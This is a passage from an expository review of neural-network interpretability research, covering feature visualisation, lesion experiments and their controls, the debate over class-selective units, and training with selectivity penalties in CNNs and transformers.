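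Geirhos and colleagues also built networks so that the synthesised images had nothing to do with the units' behaviour on photographs. They then proved a limit on how well a unit's activation for a new image can be predicted from the images that give its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Guessing the midpoint of these activations is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. For an arbitrary neural network, no method that uses the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network always exists with the same two extremes and very different behaviour in between.

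The theorem describes the worst case, and trained units may be far from it. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on synthesised images, although it covers only output units and one style of visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses and another method to confirm them.

### The cat-and-car unit

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, became the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthesised images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that the unit responds to each of these separately rather than to a shared feature.

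Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper, now rejects its conclusion and argues that the unit detects a sharp, outward-opening V shape. According to 高, he adjusted the regulariser to keep the search close to the activations that real images produce, to address the fault that Geirhos and colleagues measured. He also studied what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The whiskers and fur in the old pictures would then come from the many cats and dogs in ImageNet. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), another press account, adds that he examined the unit's connections to earlier and later units.

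Suppression is useful evidence about what a unit responds to, because a shape that can't activate the unit can still lower its response to other shapes. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises the concern that the size of a negative sum may not matter, since a rectifier turns every negative sum into zero. A ball and a blank wall, for example, both leave the unit silent. But if a V adds 3 to the unit's sum and a circle subtracts 2, a V alone gives an output of 3, a circle alone gives 0, and the two together give 1. A theory of the unit should explain why round shapes lower its output. The interpretation that the unit detects V shapes explains this easily, but "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" gives no reason for a ball to have any effect.

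The fireboat also fits the original reading poorly, since it is neither a cat nor a car. But cat legs don't fit the new reading well either, because a splayed pair makes an upside-down V and a single leg makes no V. A list of V-shaped images wouldn't settle the matter, because sharp angles are common and anyone looking for a V in a photograph will often find one. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay as a whole little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026).

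The two readings make different predictions for images that separate shape from category:

| Test image | If the unit detects V shapes | If it detects cats and car fronts separately |
|---|---|---|
| A plain V drawn on a grey background | Strong response | Little or none |
| A fox's pointed face | Strong response | Weak, unless foxes pass for cats |
| A round-faced Persian cat | Weak response | Strong response |
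| The rounded front of an old Volkswagen Beetle | Weak response | Strong response |

Drawn shapes are especially useful because the researcher can vary them one step at a time. If the unit detects Vs, its response should change smoothly as the researcher widens the angle of the V, rounds its point or turns it upside down. Olah and colleagues used artificial curves in this way, along with six other kinds of evidence, to support their interpretation of the curve units.

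A second test is to switch off some of the unit's inputs. If cats and cars reach the unit by separate routes, switching off one set of earlier units should abolish the response to cats and spare the response to cars, and switching off another set should do the reverse. This would be a double dissociation within the inputs to a single unit. If both responses instead depend on the same line and corner detectors, switching those off should weaken both. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that a neuron in a language model should be judged by what it contributes as well as by what activates it. Here, one could check whether later units that respond to flames or foxes also depend on unit 55.

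A blind test would guard against seeing Vs everywhere. One group would receive only the description "sharp V shapes", and another only "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts". Each group would then choose new photographs that should excite the unit and similar ones that should not. The better description is the one that lets people predict the activations more accurately. DeepTech深科技 describes a test of this type on 200 language-model neurons, in which 76% of the examples meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses.

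The result could also fall between the two readings. If Persian cats produced half as much activation as foxes, the unit would be responding both to V shapes and to something else about cats.

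## Removing units to see what breaks

Even agreement on what excites the cat-and-car unit would not show whether InceptionV1's answers depend on it. A unit can respond to dogs on every test and still have no effect on the output, for example if later layers give its activation almost no weight. A unit is necessary for a task if the network does the task worse without it. Researchers test this by switching the unit off.

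### The procedure

A lesion experiment on an image classifier has four steps.

1. Measure the intact network's accuracy on test images, overall and for each class.
2. Choose what to remove: one unit, a group, or a set that grows one unit at a time.
3. Replace the chosen units' activations with a value that doesn't depend on the image, and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the same images again and subtract the new accuracy from the old.

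Experimenters normally don't retrain the network before step 4, because the remaining units could take over the lost function. A lesion therefore shows which units a trained network uses, but not whether the task requires them. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed a quarter of the channels in one layer of a VGG-19, retrained the network, and repeated this until about 80% of the channels were gone. The share of images for which the correct class was among the network's five best guesses fell by less than 4 percentage points.

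The replacement value in step 3 affects how much damage removing a unit does. Most experimenters use zero. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with each channel's average activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that zero did significantly less damage. This is probably because many rectified units output zero most of the time. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1. Setting it to zero changes nothing for 90% of the images, while setting it to the mean adds a small error to the input of later layers for those same images.

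Other researchers prefer to replace a unit's output with its mean. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, chose the mean because it stops the flow of information through a channel but preserves the average signal that the next layer receives. In transformers, zeroing tends to be more disruptive than using the mean. The usual explanation, given in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), is that all components read from the shared residual stream, so deleting even an irrelevant component's usual contribution can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with the mean as a check.

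Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or one unlike anything in training. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the replacement constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to identify who received an object. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero, so most of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing. The best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean and 18% as much as an activation taken from a random other sentence.

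Morcos and colleagues also tested networks by adding random noise to every unit at once, in proportion to how much each unit's activation normally varies. This disturbs random directions in the layer instead of single units, so it measures how fragile the network is as a whole but can't identify which unit matters.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether class-selective units matter more than others. They removed units one at a time from three classifiers: a small fully connected network for MNIST digits, their 11-layer CIFAR-10 network, and their ImageNet ResNet. They compared each unit's selectivity index with the resulting increase in test loss, a measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence.

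Selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance. On MNIST, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. In the ResNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

Another of their experiments suggested that networks that depend heavily on single units tend to generalise worse. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, those that did worst on new images also lost accuracy fastest. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that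 studying such units or synthesising their preferred inputs could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy for each class separately. Their best-known example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The images that activate it most show beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

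Other units in the bed unit's layer also had large effects on particular classes. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part.

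The largest of 365 class drops will look big partly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations, removed random mixtures of units, and took the largest class drop in the same way. Removing real units produced larger drops. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class its removal would hurt most. On units from networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

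Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiments, accepted the point about single classes but found the relationship weak. They report a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest change in accuracy on any one class when the unit is removed. Drops count as negative changes, so more selective units tended to cause larger drops. But selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units (the square of the correlation). Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

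The two sides' measurements are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing any one unit barely changes overall accuracy, and that removing selective units does less overall damage than removing others. A unit that helps with one class in 365 can't change the average much. The class-by-class results contradict the suggestion that selective units are useless. Testing whether they are harmful requires training networks with selectivity suppressed. An important part of the original claim still holds, namely that a high selectivity score is weak evidence that a unit is necessary, even for its preferred class.

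A unit's weights are a better guide to its overall importance. Of the properties Zhou and colleagues tested, only the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted its effect on overall accuracy in the expected direction. In a small digit classifier, Meyes and colleagues found that the units whose incoming weights had changed most during training were generally the most important.

### Why mixing layers misleads

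Amjad and colleagues offer another explanation for the negative correlations. Selectivity usually rises with depth, while lesions to early layers usually do more damage. Suppose two early units have selectivity scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers performance by 4 and 6 points. Two late units have scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers performance by 1 and 2 points. Selectivity then correlates positively with damage within each layer but negatively across all four units, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

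To test the idea, Amjad and colleagues ranked the units of fully connected networks by mutual information with the class or by KL selectivity, then removed them in order. When they ranked all the units in a network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random, because most of the low-scoring units were in the first layer. Within a single layer, removing the high-scoring units generally did the most harm.

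This probably explains only part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues had also looked at each layer separately and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues report that their own measures were only weakly linked to importance in networks trained with it.

### Finding the units that a class needs

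Instead of starting with selective units, Bau and colleagues started with a class and looked for the units it needs. In their 2020 study of VGG-16, they removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked the units by the damage to one class. The four that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole sets of units:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
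|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 0.27% |

The two columns use different tests. The ski resort column only tests whether the network can tell ski resorts from everything else on a balanced set of images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The right-hand column uses the ordinary test of choosing among all 365 classes.

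Removing 20 units from this layer nearly abolished the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, which is one half of a double dissociation. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points. Within this layer, then, a small set of units was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class.

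However, the sets overlap, so the layer isn't divided into 365 separate groups, one for each scene class. The units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many classes, which makes sense for a concept like snow that appears in many scenes.

Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image generator trained on pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. They also forced 20 door units on. This easily added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so a unit's effect depends on the activity in the rest of the network.

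### Redundancy

Removing a unit can also have no effect on a function that the unit serves. Suppose units A and B both detect beds, and a later layer reports a bed if either is active. Removing only one of them has no effect because the other still works, but removing both makes the network miss every bed. An experimenter who tested units one at a time would conclude that neither is involved in detecting beds.

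Meyes and colleagues removed units from the first hidden layer of a digit classifier, which had 20 units. Removing unit 12 cut overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing unit 19 cut it by 11.6, mostly by impairing the network's recognition of ones. When they removed both, the network also misread more than half of the sixes, all of which it had read correctly when either unit was removed alone.

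Amjad and colleagues point out the opposite problem, in which units carry information only jointly. The two units in the toy modular layer that identified the animal by whether they agreed are an example, since removing either one destroys the information. Measuring selectivity would not detect these units at all, but removing a single unit would reveal their role. The duplicate bed detectors would show up in a selectivity measurement but not when only one of them is removed.

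Ghorbani and Zou handle both problems by averaging over many combinations of lesions. Their measure is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Put all the units in a random order, and let $S$ be the set of units that come before unit $i$. If $V(S)$ is the network's accuracy with only the units in $S$ working, the value of unit $i$ is

$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\,\big]$

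where the average is over all possible orders. For the two bed detectors, let $V$ be 1 if the network can recognise beds and 0 if it can't. Unit A adds 1 when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after, so its value is 1/2, and so is B's. Single lesions would have scored both at 0.

Calculating the values exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by sampling. In Inception-v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet with 17,216 channels, removing the 10 highest-scoring channels cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels did not affect accuracy. A few channels can therefore be vital to the whole network even when most single lesions have small effects.

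Redundancy varies a lot, even between layers of one network. Amjad and colleagues studied a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers. About 70 of the 250 units in the third layer were active, and removing those 70 made classification impossible. In the fourth layer, 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but the network lost the ability to classify only after about 250 units were removed. *Frivolous Units* (2019) found that the number of redundant or removable units consistently rises as networks get wider, so removing one unit is likely to reveal less in a wide network than in a narrow one.

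### Removing groups

Removing groups of units gets around some of this redundancy, but researchers have to choose the groups. Zhou and colleagues chose greedily, at each step removing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. After five removals, accuracy on the class had fallen by about 28 points on average, and after ten it had fallen by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

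Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, chose groups by how the units respond. They tested AlexNet with 50 ImageNet classes, and VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 with eight. For each class, they described every unit by two numbers:

- its selectivity, here the mean activation for that class minus the mean for other classes;
- its magnitude, the mean activation over all images.

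They split each layer into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each group into four by magnitude. They set the resulting 16 equal groups to zero one at a time. To measure the damage, they counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. Removing selective units that were not strongly active did much less. This fits a weakness of the selectivity index, which can be high for a unit that hardly responds to anything. Setting such a unit to zero removes almost no activity. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations between selectivity and damage because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixed strongly active units with weakly active ones.

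The size of the effect depended on the class and the layer. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing the critical group lowered the rank of the bookcase class by nearly 300 places. For juncos, which are small birds, the drop never exceeded 60 places and was largest in the last hidden layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, other groups mattered too. These are the two networks with skip connections, but they differ from the others in many other ways too.

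The study also tested linear probes, a popular shortcut in which researchers train a simple classifier to read the class from a group of units. Probes worked well both on units that prefer the class and on units that respond more to everything else. Removing the second kind had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class, so its answer did not depend on the class information in those units.

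### What a lesion needs to be compared with

If removing 20 dog units harms the recognition of dogs, removing 20 other units might have done the same, so the simplest control is to remove equally many random units. These should come from the same layers, since early layers are often more fragile than late ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses this control in a small language model, Pythia-160M. Removing 2,672 neurons that have close counterparts in another model sharply worsened Pythia's predictions. The paper compares this with the effect of removing 2,672 other neurons, drawn at random five times with the same spread over the layers. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) likewise compares class-specific neurons in an audio model with an equal number of random ones.

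Experimenters who select units because removing them lowers accuracy on a class must test those units on new images, or some of the apparent drop will be due to chance. Bau and colleagues ranked units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on held-out images.

Matching the number of units doesn't match the size of the disturbance. Setting 20 very active units to zero changes a layer far more than setting 20 faint ones to zero, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to any large change. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a control for this. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which process the patches of an image in sequence. (The study uses "selectivity" for the way a Mamba layer adjusts its processing to the input, which has nothing to do with preferring a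 class.)

Kousar and Zia removed the output of whole attention or Mamba blocks, not single units. They replaced a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$, which adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. As a control, they left the block working and added the entries of $\Delta$ in shuffled order. If $\Delta$ is (3, −1, 0), for example, the control might add (0, 3, −1). This disturbance is just as large and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

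In the smallest MambaVision model, the most harmful single-block removal lowered accuracy by 1.13 points. The shuffled disturbance lowered it by 1.29 points, averaged over ten shuffles, so the drop is no evidence that the network needed what the block computed. In an ordinary lesion study, which lacks this control, the block would have appeared to be the most important in the network. Over all 12 blocks, the average difference between real and shuffled lesions was indistinguishable from zero.

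The control can detect a real loss of content. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer without Mamba layers, some real lesions reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones. But the control is imperfect because shuffling can put large values into channels where values are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling reduced performance by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real lesion. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision that kept every value in its own channel and flipped the signs of about half of them. It gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

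Content did matter when they removed several blocks together. Removing all six attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Shuffled disturbances to the same blocks, arranged to add up across blocks much as the real ones do, lowered it by 7.8 points. The blocks evidently compensate for one another's removal, as the two bed detectors do.

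The size of the disturbance may also explain some of the damage in the group lesions by Hayne and colleagues, because the group whose removal did the most damage was among the most active. Size can't be the whole explanation, since removing highly active but unselective groups did little harm in AlexNet and VGG16. A control that matched the lesions for disturbance size would show how much of the damage size accounts for.

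Researchers can also do the reverse of a lesion, restoring units in a network whose input is damaged. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines how speckle, a grainy noise that affects radar images, affects a network that reconstructs images. If the neurons that respond to speckle caused the errors, restoring them should have improved the reconstruction. Restoring 36 such neurons, with six other sets of neurons as controls, did not improve it.

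## Do networks need class-selective units to learn?

Lesions can't show whether a network had to develop class-selective units. If removing a dog unit halves accuracy on dogs, the later layers had learned to use that unit, but a network that never developed one might recognise dogs just as well by other means. A harmless lesion doesn't show that the network never needed selective units either, because they may have mattered early in training and become redundant since.

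Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers while pushing the units' class selectivity up or down, then compared the results with those of ordinary training.

### The selectivity regulariser

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to the usual loss, which they call the selectivity regulariser:

$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$

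The first term measures classification error. Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class *c*. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean class selectivity index of the network's units, and the experimenter chooses $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. With $\alpha$ = −1 and a mean index of 0.35, selectivity adds 0.35 to the loss. For comparison, random guessing among 200 classes gives a classification loss of about 5.3.

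The method uses the selectivity index rather than precision because it needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights. Leavitt and Morcos average the index within each layer and then across layers, so that later layers don't dominate because they have more units. If a layer of 64 units averages 0.1 and a layer of 512 units averages 0.5, $\mu_{SI}$ is 0.3, while the average over all the units would be 0.46.

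### What happened to accuracy

For each value of $\alpha$, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Network and dataset | Mean index, ordinary training | Mean index, with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
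| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% without a penalty on class selectivity to a peak of 53.60% at $\alpha$ = −1. It returned to its starting level at −3 and fell steadily as $\alpha$ dropped below −3.5. Leavitt and Morcos report in the published version that a ResNet50 on the same dataset gained 1 point. VGG16, which has no skip connections, also tolerates low selectivity, so the tolerance doesn't depend on them.

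The gain in ResNet18 doesn't prove that selectivity was lowering the network's accuracy. Many kinds of penalty improve accuracy on new images by limiting overfitting, and Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class. Applying a similarly strong penalty to an unrelated property of the units would help separate the two explanations.

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the weakest setting tested. ResNet18 fell to about 25% at $\alpha$ = 5. Leavitt and Morcos checked two ways in which the regulariser might have done this damage without selectivity being to blame:

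- **Dead units.** In ResNet20, raising selectivity left many units that never activated. A dead unit can't recover, because a rectifier blocks the signal that would adjust its weights. Leavitt and Morcos switched to a "leaky" rectifier, which lets a fraction of each negative sum through. The dead units disappeared, but accuracy still collapsed.
- **Nearly silent units.** These can also have a high index. But at $\alpha$ = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points, most of its units still responded to more than 80% of the images.

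The effect also depended on layer depth. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet20's. Penalising it in only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Selective units seem more useful in late layers, although increasing selectivity there was also harmful.

### Where the class information went

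An accurate classifier must carry class information somewhere. The penalty may have only rotated the class-selective directions away from single units, where the regulariser would not penalise them.

Leavitt and Morcos first tested this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which matches weighted combinations of units in one network with those in another. It gives a distance between two layers that doesn't change if one is rotated. The baseline was the distance between networks trained with the same penalty, which still differ a little because of their random starting weights. If the penalty only rotated the layers, the distance between a penalised network and an ordinary one should be no greater than this baseline. It was significantly greater at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18.

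CCA shows that the penalty did more than rotate the layers, but it doesn't show that the penalty removed selectivity. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation with the highest average selectivity index. The highest index they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had also reduced selectivity in combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed about the same at every penalty strength, so class information close to the output may have moved into combinations of units.

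The search's average over all the directions in a layer could hide a few selective ones. The search also considers only weighted sums, so it would miss information like that in the toy modular layer, where two units identify the animal by whether they agree.

### What "neither necessary nor sufficient" means

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to perform well. It is unnecessary in the sense that training can produce accurate networks whose units have very little class selectivity on average. A network trained in the ordinary way may still depend on its selective units. For example, the bed unit that Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet matters to that network, even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one.

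A low mean index also leaves room for a few highly selective units. With a mean of 0.07, one unit in 20 could score 0.9 if the rest averaged below 0.03. With a mean of 0.01, at most about one unit in 90 could score that high, but ResNet20 had lost about 2 points by the time its mean fell that low.

The experiments also do not show that networks can do without specialised units in general, because the penalty barely affects units selective for features such as vertical edges rather than for classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite Jumpei Ukita (2018), who found that removing units selective for orientation harmed classification more than removing less selective ones.

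The claim that class selectivity is not sufficient for good performance is a weaker one. A network with perfect detectors for half its classes and none for the rest would have very selective units but poor accuracy. The surprising result is that adding even a little selectivity made the networks perform worse.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) conclude from such cases that a striking picture of one unit encourages people to assume, without testing, that the unit handles a distinct part of the task and that its behaviour is typical of the network. They want researchers to turn both assumptions into hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

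### Selectivity over the course of training

If networks can do without selective units, it is odd that ordinary training produces so many. Ranadive and colleagues looked for the reason in the first few epochs, or passes through the training images. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured the index after each one. They number the network's four successive stages 4 to 7. (They call these stages "modules", but only because of their place in the design. Nothing implies that each serves a separate function.)

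The early peak in selectivity came during the first epoch, and the rise was visible after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the way through that epoch. The fall in stages 4 to 6 took only a few more epochs. At the end of training, the mean selectivity index was about 0.7 in stage 7, 0.4 in stage 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two stages.

Ranadive and colleagues then lesioned the networks at different points in training. Within one stage, they switched off more and more channels, starting either with the most selective or in random order. Removing selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later. The trend was strongest in stage 6, visible in stage 4 and unclear in stage 5. Random lesions did about the same damage throughout training.

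Even in the early epochs, however, random lesions to stages 4 to 6 did more damage than selective ones, and this was also true in the finished network. In stage 7, selective lesions did more damage at every point in training, which makes sense for the stage closest to the class scores. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective channels in earlier stages of a finished network are mostly left over from the first epochs. But part of the difference in damage could come from how active the channels are, since Hayne and colleagues found that removing selective units does little harm if they are only weakly active.

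### Suppressing the early surge

To test whether the surge is useful, Ranadive and colleagues applied the selectivity regulariser to stages 4 to 6 during different periods of training, with a strong penalty ($\alpha$ = −20).

| When the penalty was on | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | Normal accuracy |
| From epoch 5 onward | Almost normal |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 onward | Similar to no penalty |
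| From epoch 0 onward | Clearly worse, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| First four epochs only | Worse at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

The penalty did lasting harm only if it was on during the first epoch and stayed on. Ranadive and colleagues describe the early selective channels as critical to successful training, but the last row of the table weakens that claim. A network without the early surge can still reach normal accuracy if the penalty is later removed. The surge seems to matter most for networks that can't develop selective channels afterwards.

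The strength of the penalty matters too. Starting the penalty at epoch 0 made little difference at $\alpha$ = −1, did some harm at −5, and did a lot at −10 and −20. This fits an earlier result from Leavitt and Morcos, who got much the same results whether they phased the penalty in over the first epochs or applied it in full from the start.

A penalty of −20 may also disrupt early training for reasons unrelated to what selective channels do. At a mean selectivity index of 0.3, it adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the 6.9 that an untrained network incurs by guessing randomly among 1,000 classes. Penalising some other property just as heavily during the first epoch would show whether the disruption is specific to selectivity.

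Ranadive and colleagues also tried boosting selectivity early in training, for the first four epochs or for a single epoch, and every version lowered accuracy. In the first few epochs, both boosting and suppressing selectivity made the networks predict a few classes far too often.

### Do skip connections explain the surge?

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that an untrained ResNet behaves almost like a linear network, one whose layers only compute weighted sums. In their account, all its layers then learn crude class-selective features together. Skip connections carry these features from early stages to later ones, which use them as a shortcut for predicting the class. As training continues, the later layers learn better features of their own and the early selectivity fades.

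Their evidence comes from a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when images that produce similar activations in one layer also produce similar activations in another. The similarity of stage 4 to both stage 7 and the final fully connected layer was high in the first few epochs, then dropped and stayed low for the rest of training.

That is what the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is indirect. Skip connections could make early and late layers similar even if the connections don't carry class-selective information. The measure also doesn't show that later layers use the selective channels. In their abstract, Ranadive and colleagues call the shortcut idea speculation and say the mechanism is still unknown.

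They did not test a plain network, which has no skip connections. One could train a plain network and a ResNet with the same layers on the same images, and track selectivity in both. If skip connections are responsible, the plain network should have a smaller surge in selectivity in its early stages, and penalizing selectivity from epoch 0 should hurt it no more than penalizing it from epoch 5. If the surge and the harm are the same in both networks, something other than skip connections must be responsible. Because plain networks may learn more slowly, the two should be compared at equal accuracy as well as at equal epochs.

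A suitable pair of networks, one with skip connections and one without, is hard to find. Oyedotun, Shabayek and colleagues (2020) note that plain networks with more than 15 layers are hard to train, so the 18-layer pair built by He and colleagues is near the practical limit. But Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in ResNet18 and ResNet34 surged only in stages 6 and 7. An 18-layer ResNet would therefore show little early surge to compare with the plain network. Experimenters could instead keep ResNet-50 and gradually weaken its skip connections, say to 75% and then 50% of their normal strength, to see whether the surge shrinks.

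The closest existing evidence from a plain network is Leavitt and Morcos's VGG16, which tolerated a penalty on class selectivity from the start of training. Their ResNets tolerated it too, and the study did not vary when the penalty began.

### Tests in transformers

The closest experiments in transformers target monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, rather than class-selective ones. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, score an activation *z* by how far it lies from the neuron's mean $\bar{z}$, relative to the neuron's variance $S^2$:

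$\phi(z) = \dfrac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$

A neuron that outputs 10 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest scores 99 when active, while one that outputs 10 for half of inputs and 0 for the rest scores 1. The measure needs no class labels, but it detects rare activation, so a neuron that responds to ten unrelated rare things can score as high as one that responds to a single thing.

Wang and colleagues suppressed the highest-scoring neurons while fine-tuning pretrained models. BERT, a language model, improved from 79.6 to 80.2 on a set of language tasks. Swin-B, an image transformer, stayed at 85.1% on ImageNet and reached 85.2% with tuned settings. But in Swin-B, each training step reduced the neurons' scores by only 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary fine-tuning. Because the neurons changed so little, the gains are weak evidence about whether the models needed them.

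Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, later penalised the top 2% of scores in two middle layers during the main training of Pythia language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. With the penalty, the largest model's accuracy on science questions rose from 79.1% to 81.5% on SciQ but fell from 52.2% to 50.4% on ARC-Easy. On the harder ARC-Challenge, it rose from 22.5% to 23.0%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The models received only a tenth of Pythia's usual training, and the penalty acted on the output of whole transformer blocks rather than on MLP neurons.

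*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that training should encourage monosemantic neurons. It adds a term that makes features less correlated while a language model learns from people's preferences between answers, which improved the model's performance on three datasets. But lower correlation, like rare activation, is only a proxy for monosemanticity. The two lines of work don't directly contradict each other, because they changed different properties at different points in training. Neither tests class selectivity.

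*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) falls between a lesion experiment and a training experiment, because it sets the weights of neurons selective for a grammatical role to zero and then fine-tunes the model, so other neurons can take over. Removing neurons selective for location or manner had little or no effect. The fine-tuned model evidently didn't need those neurons, but it could have developed new selective ones.

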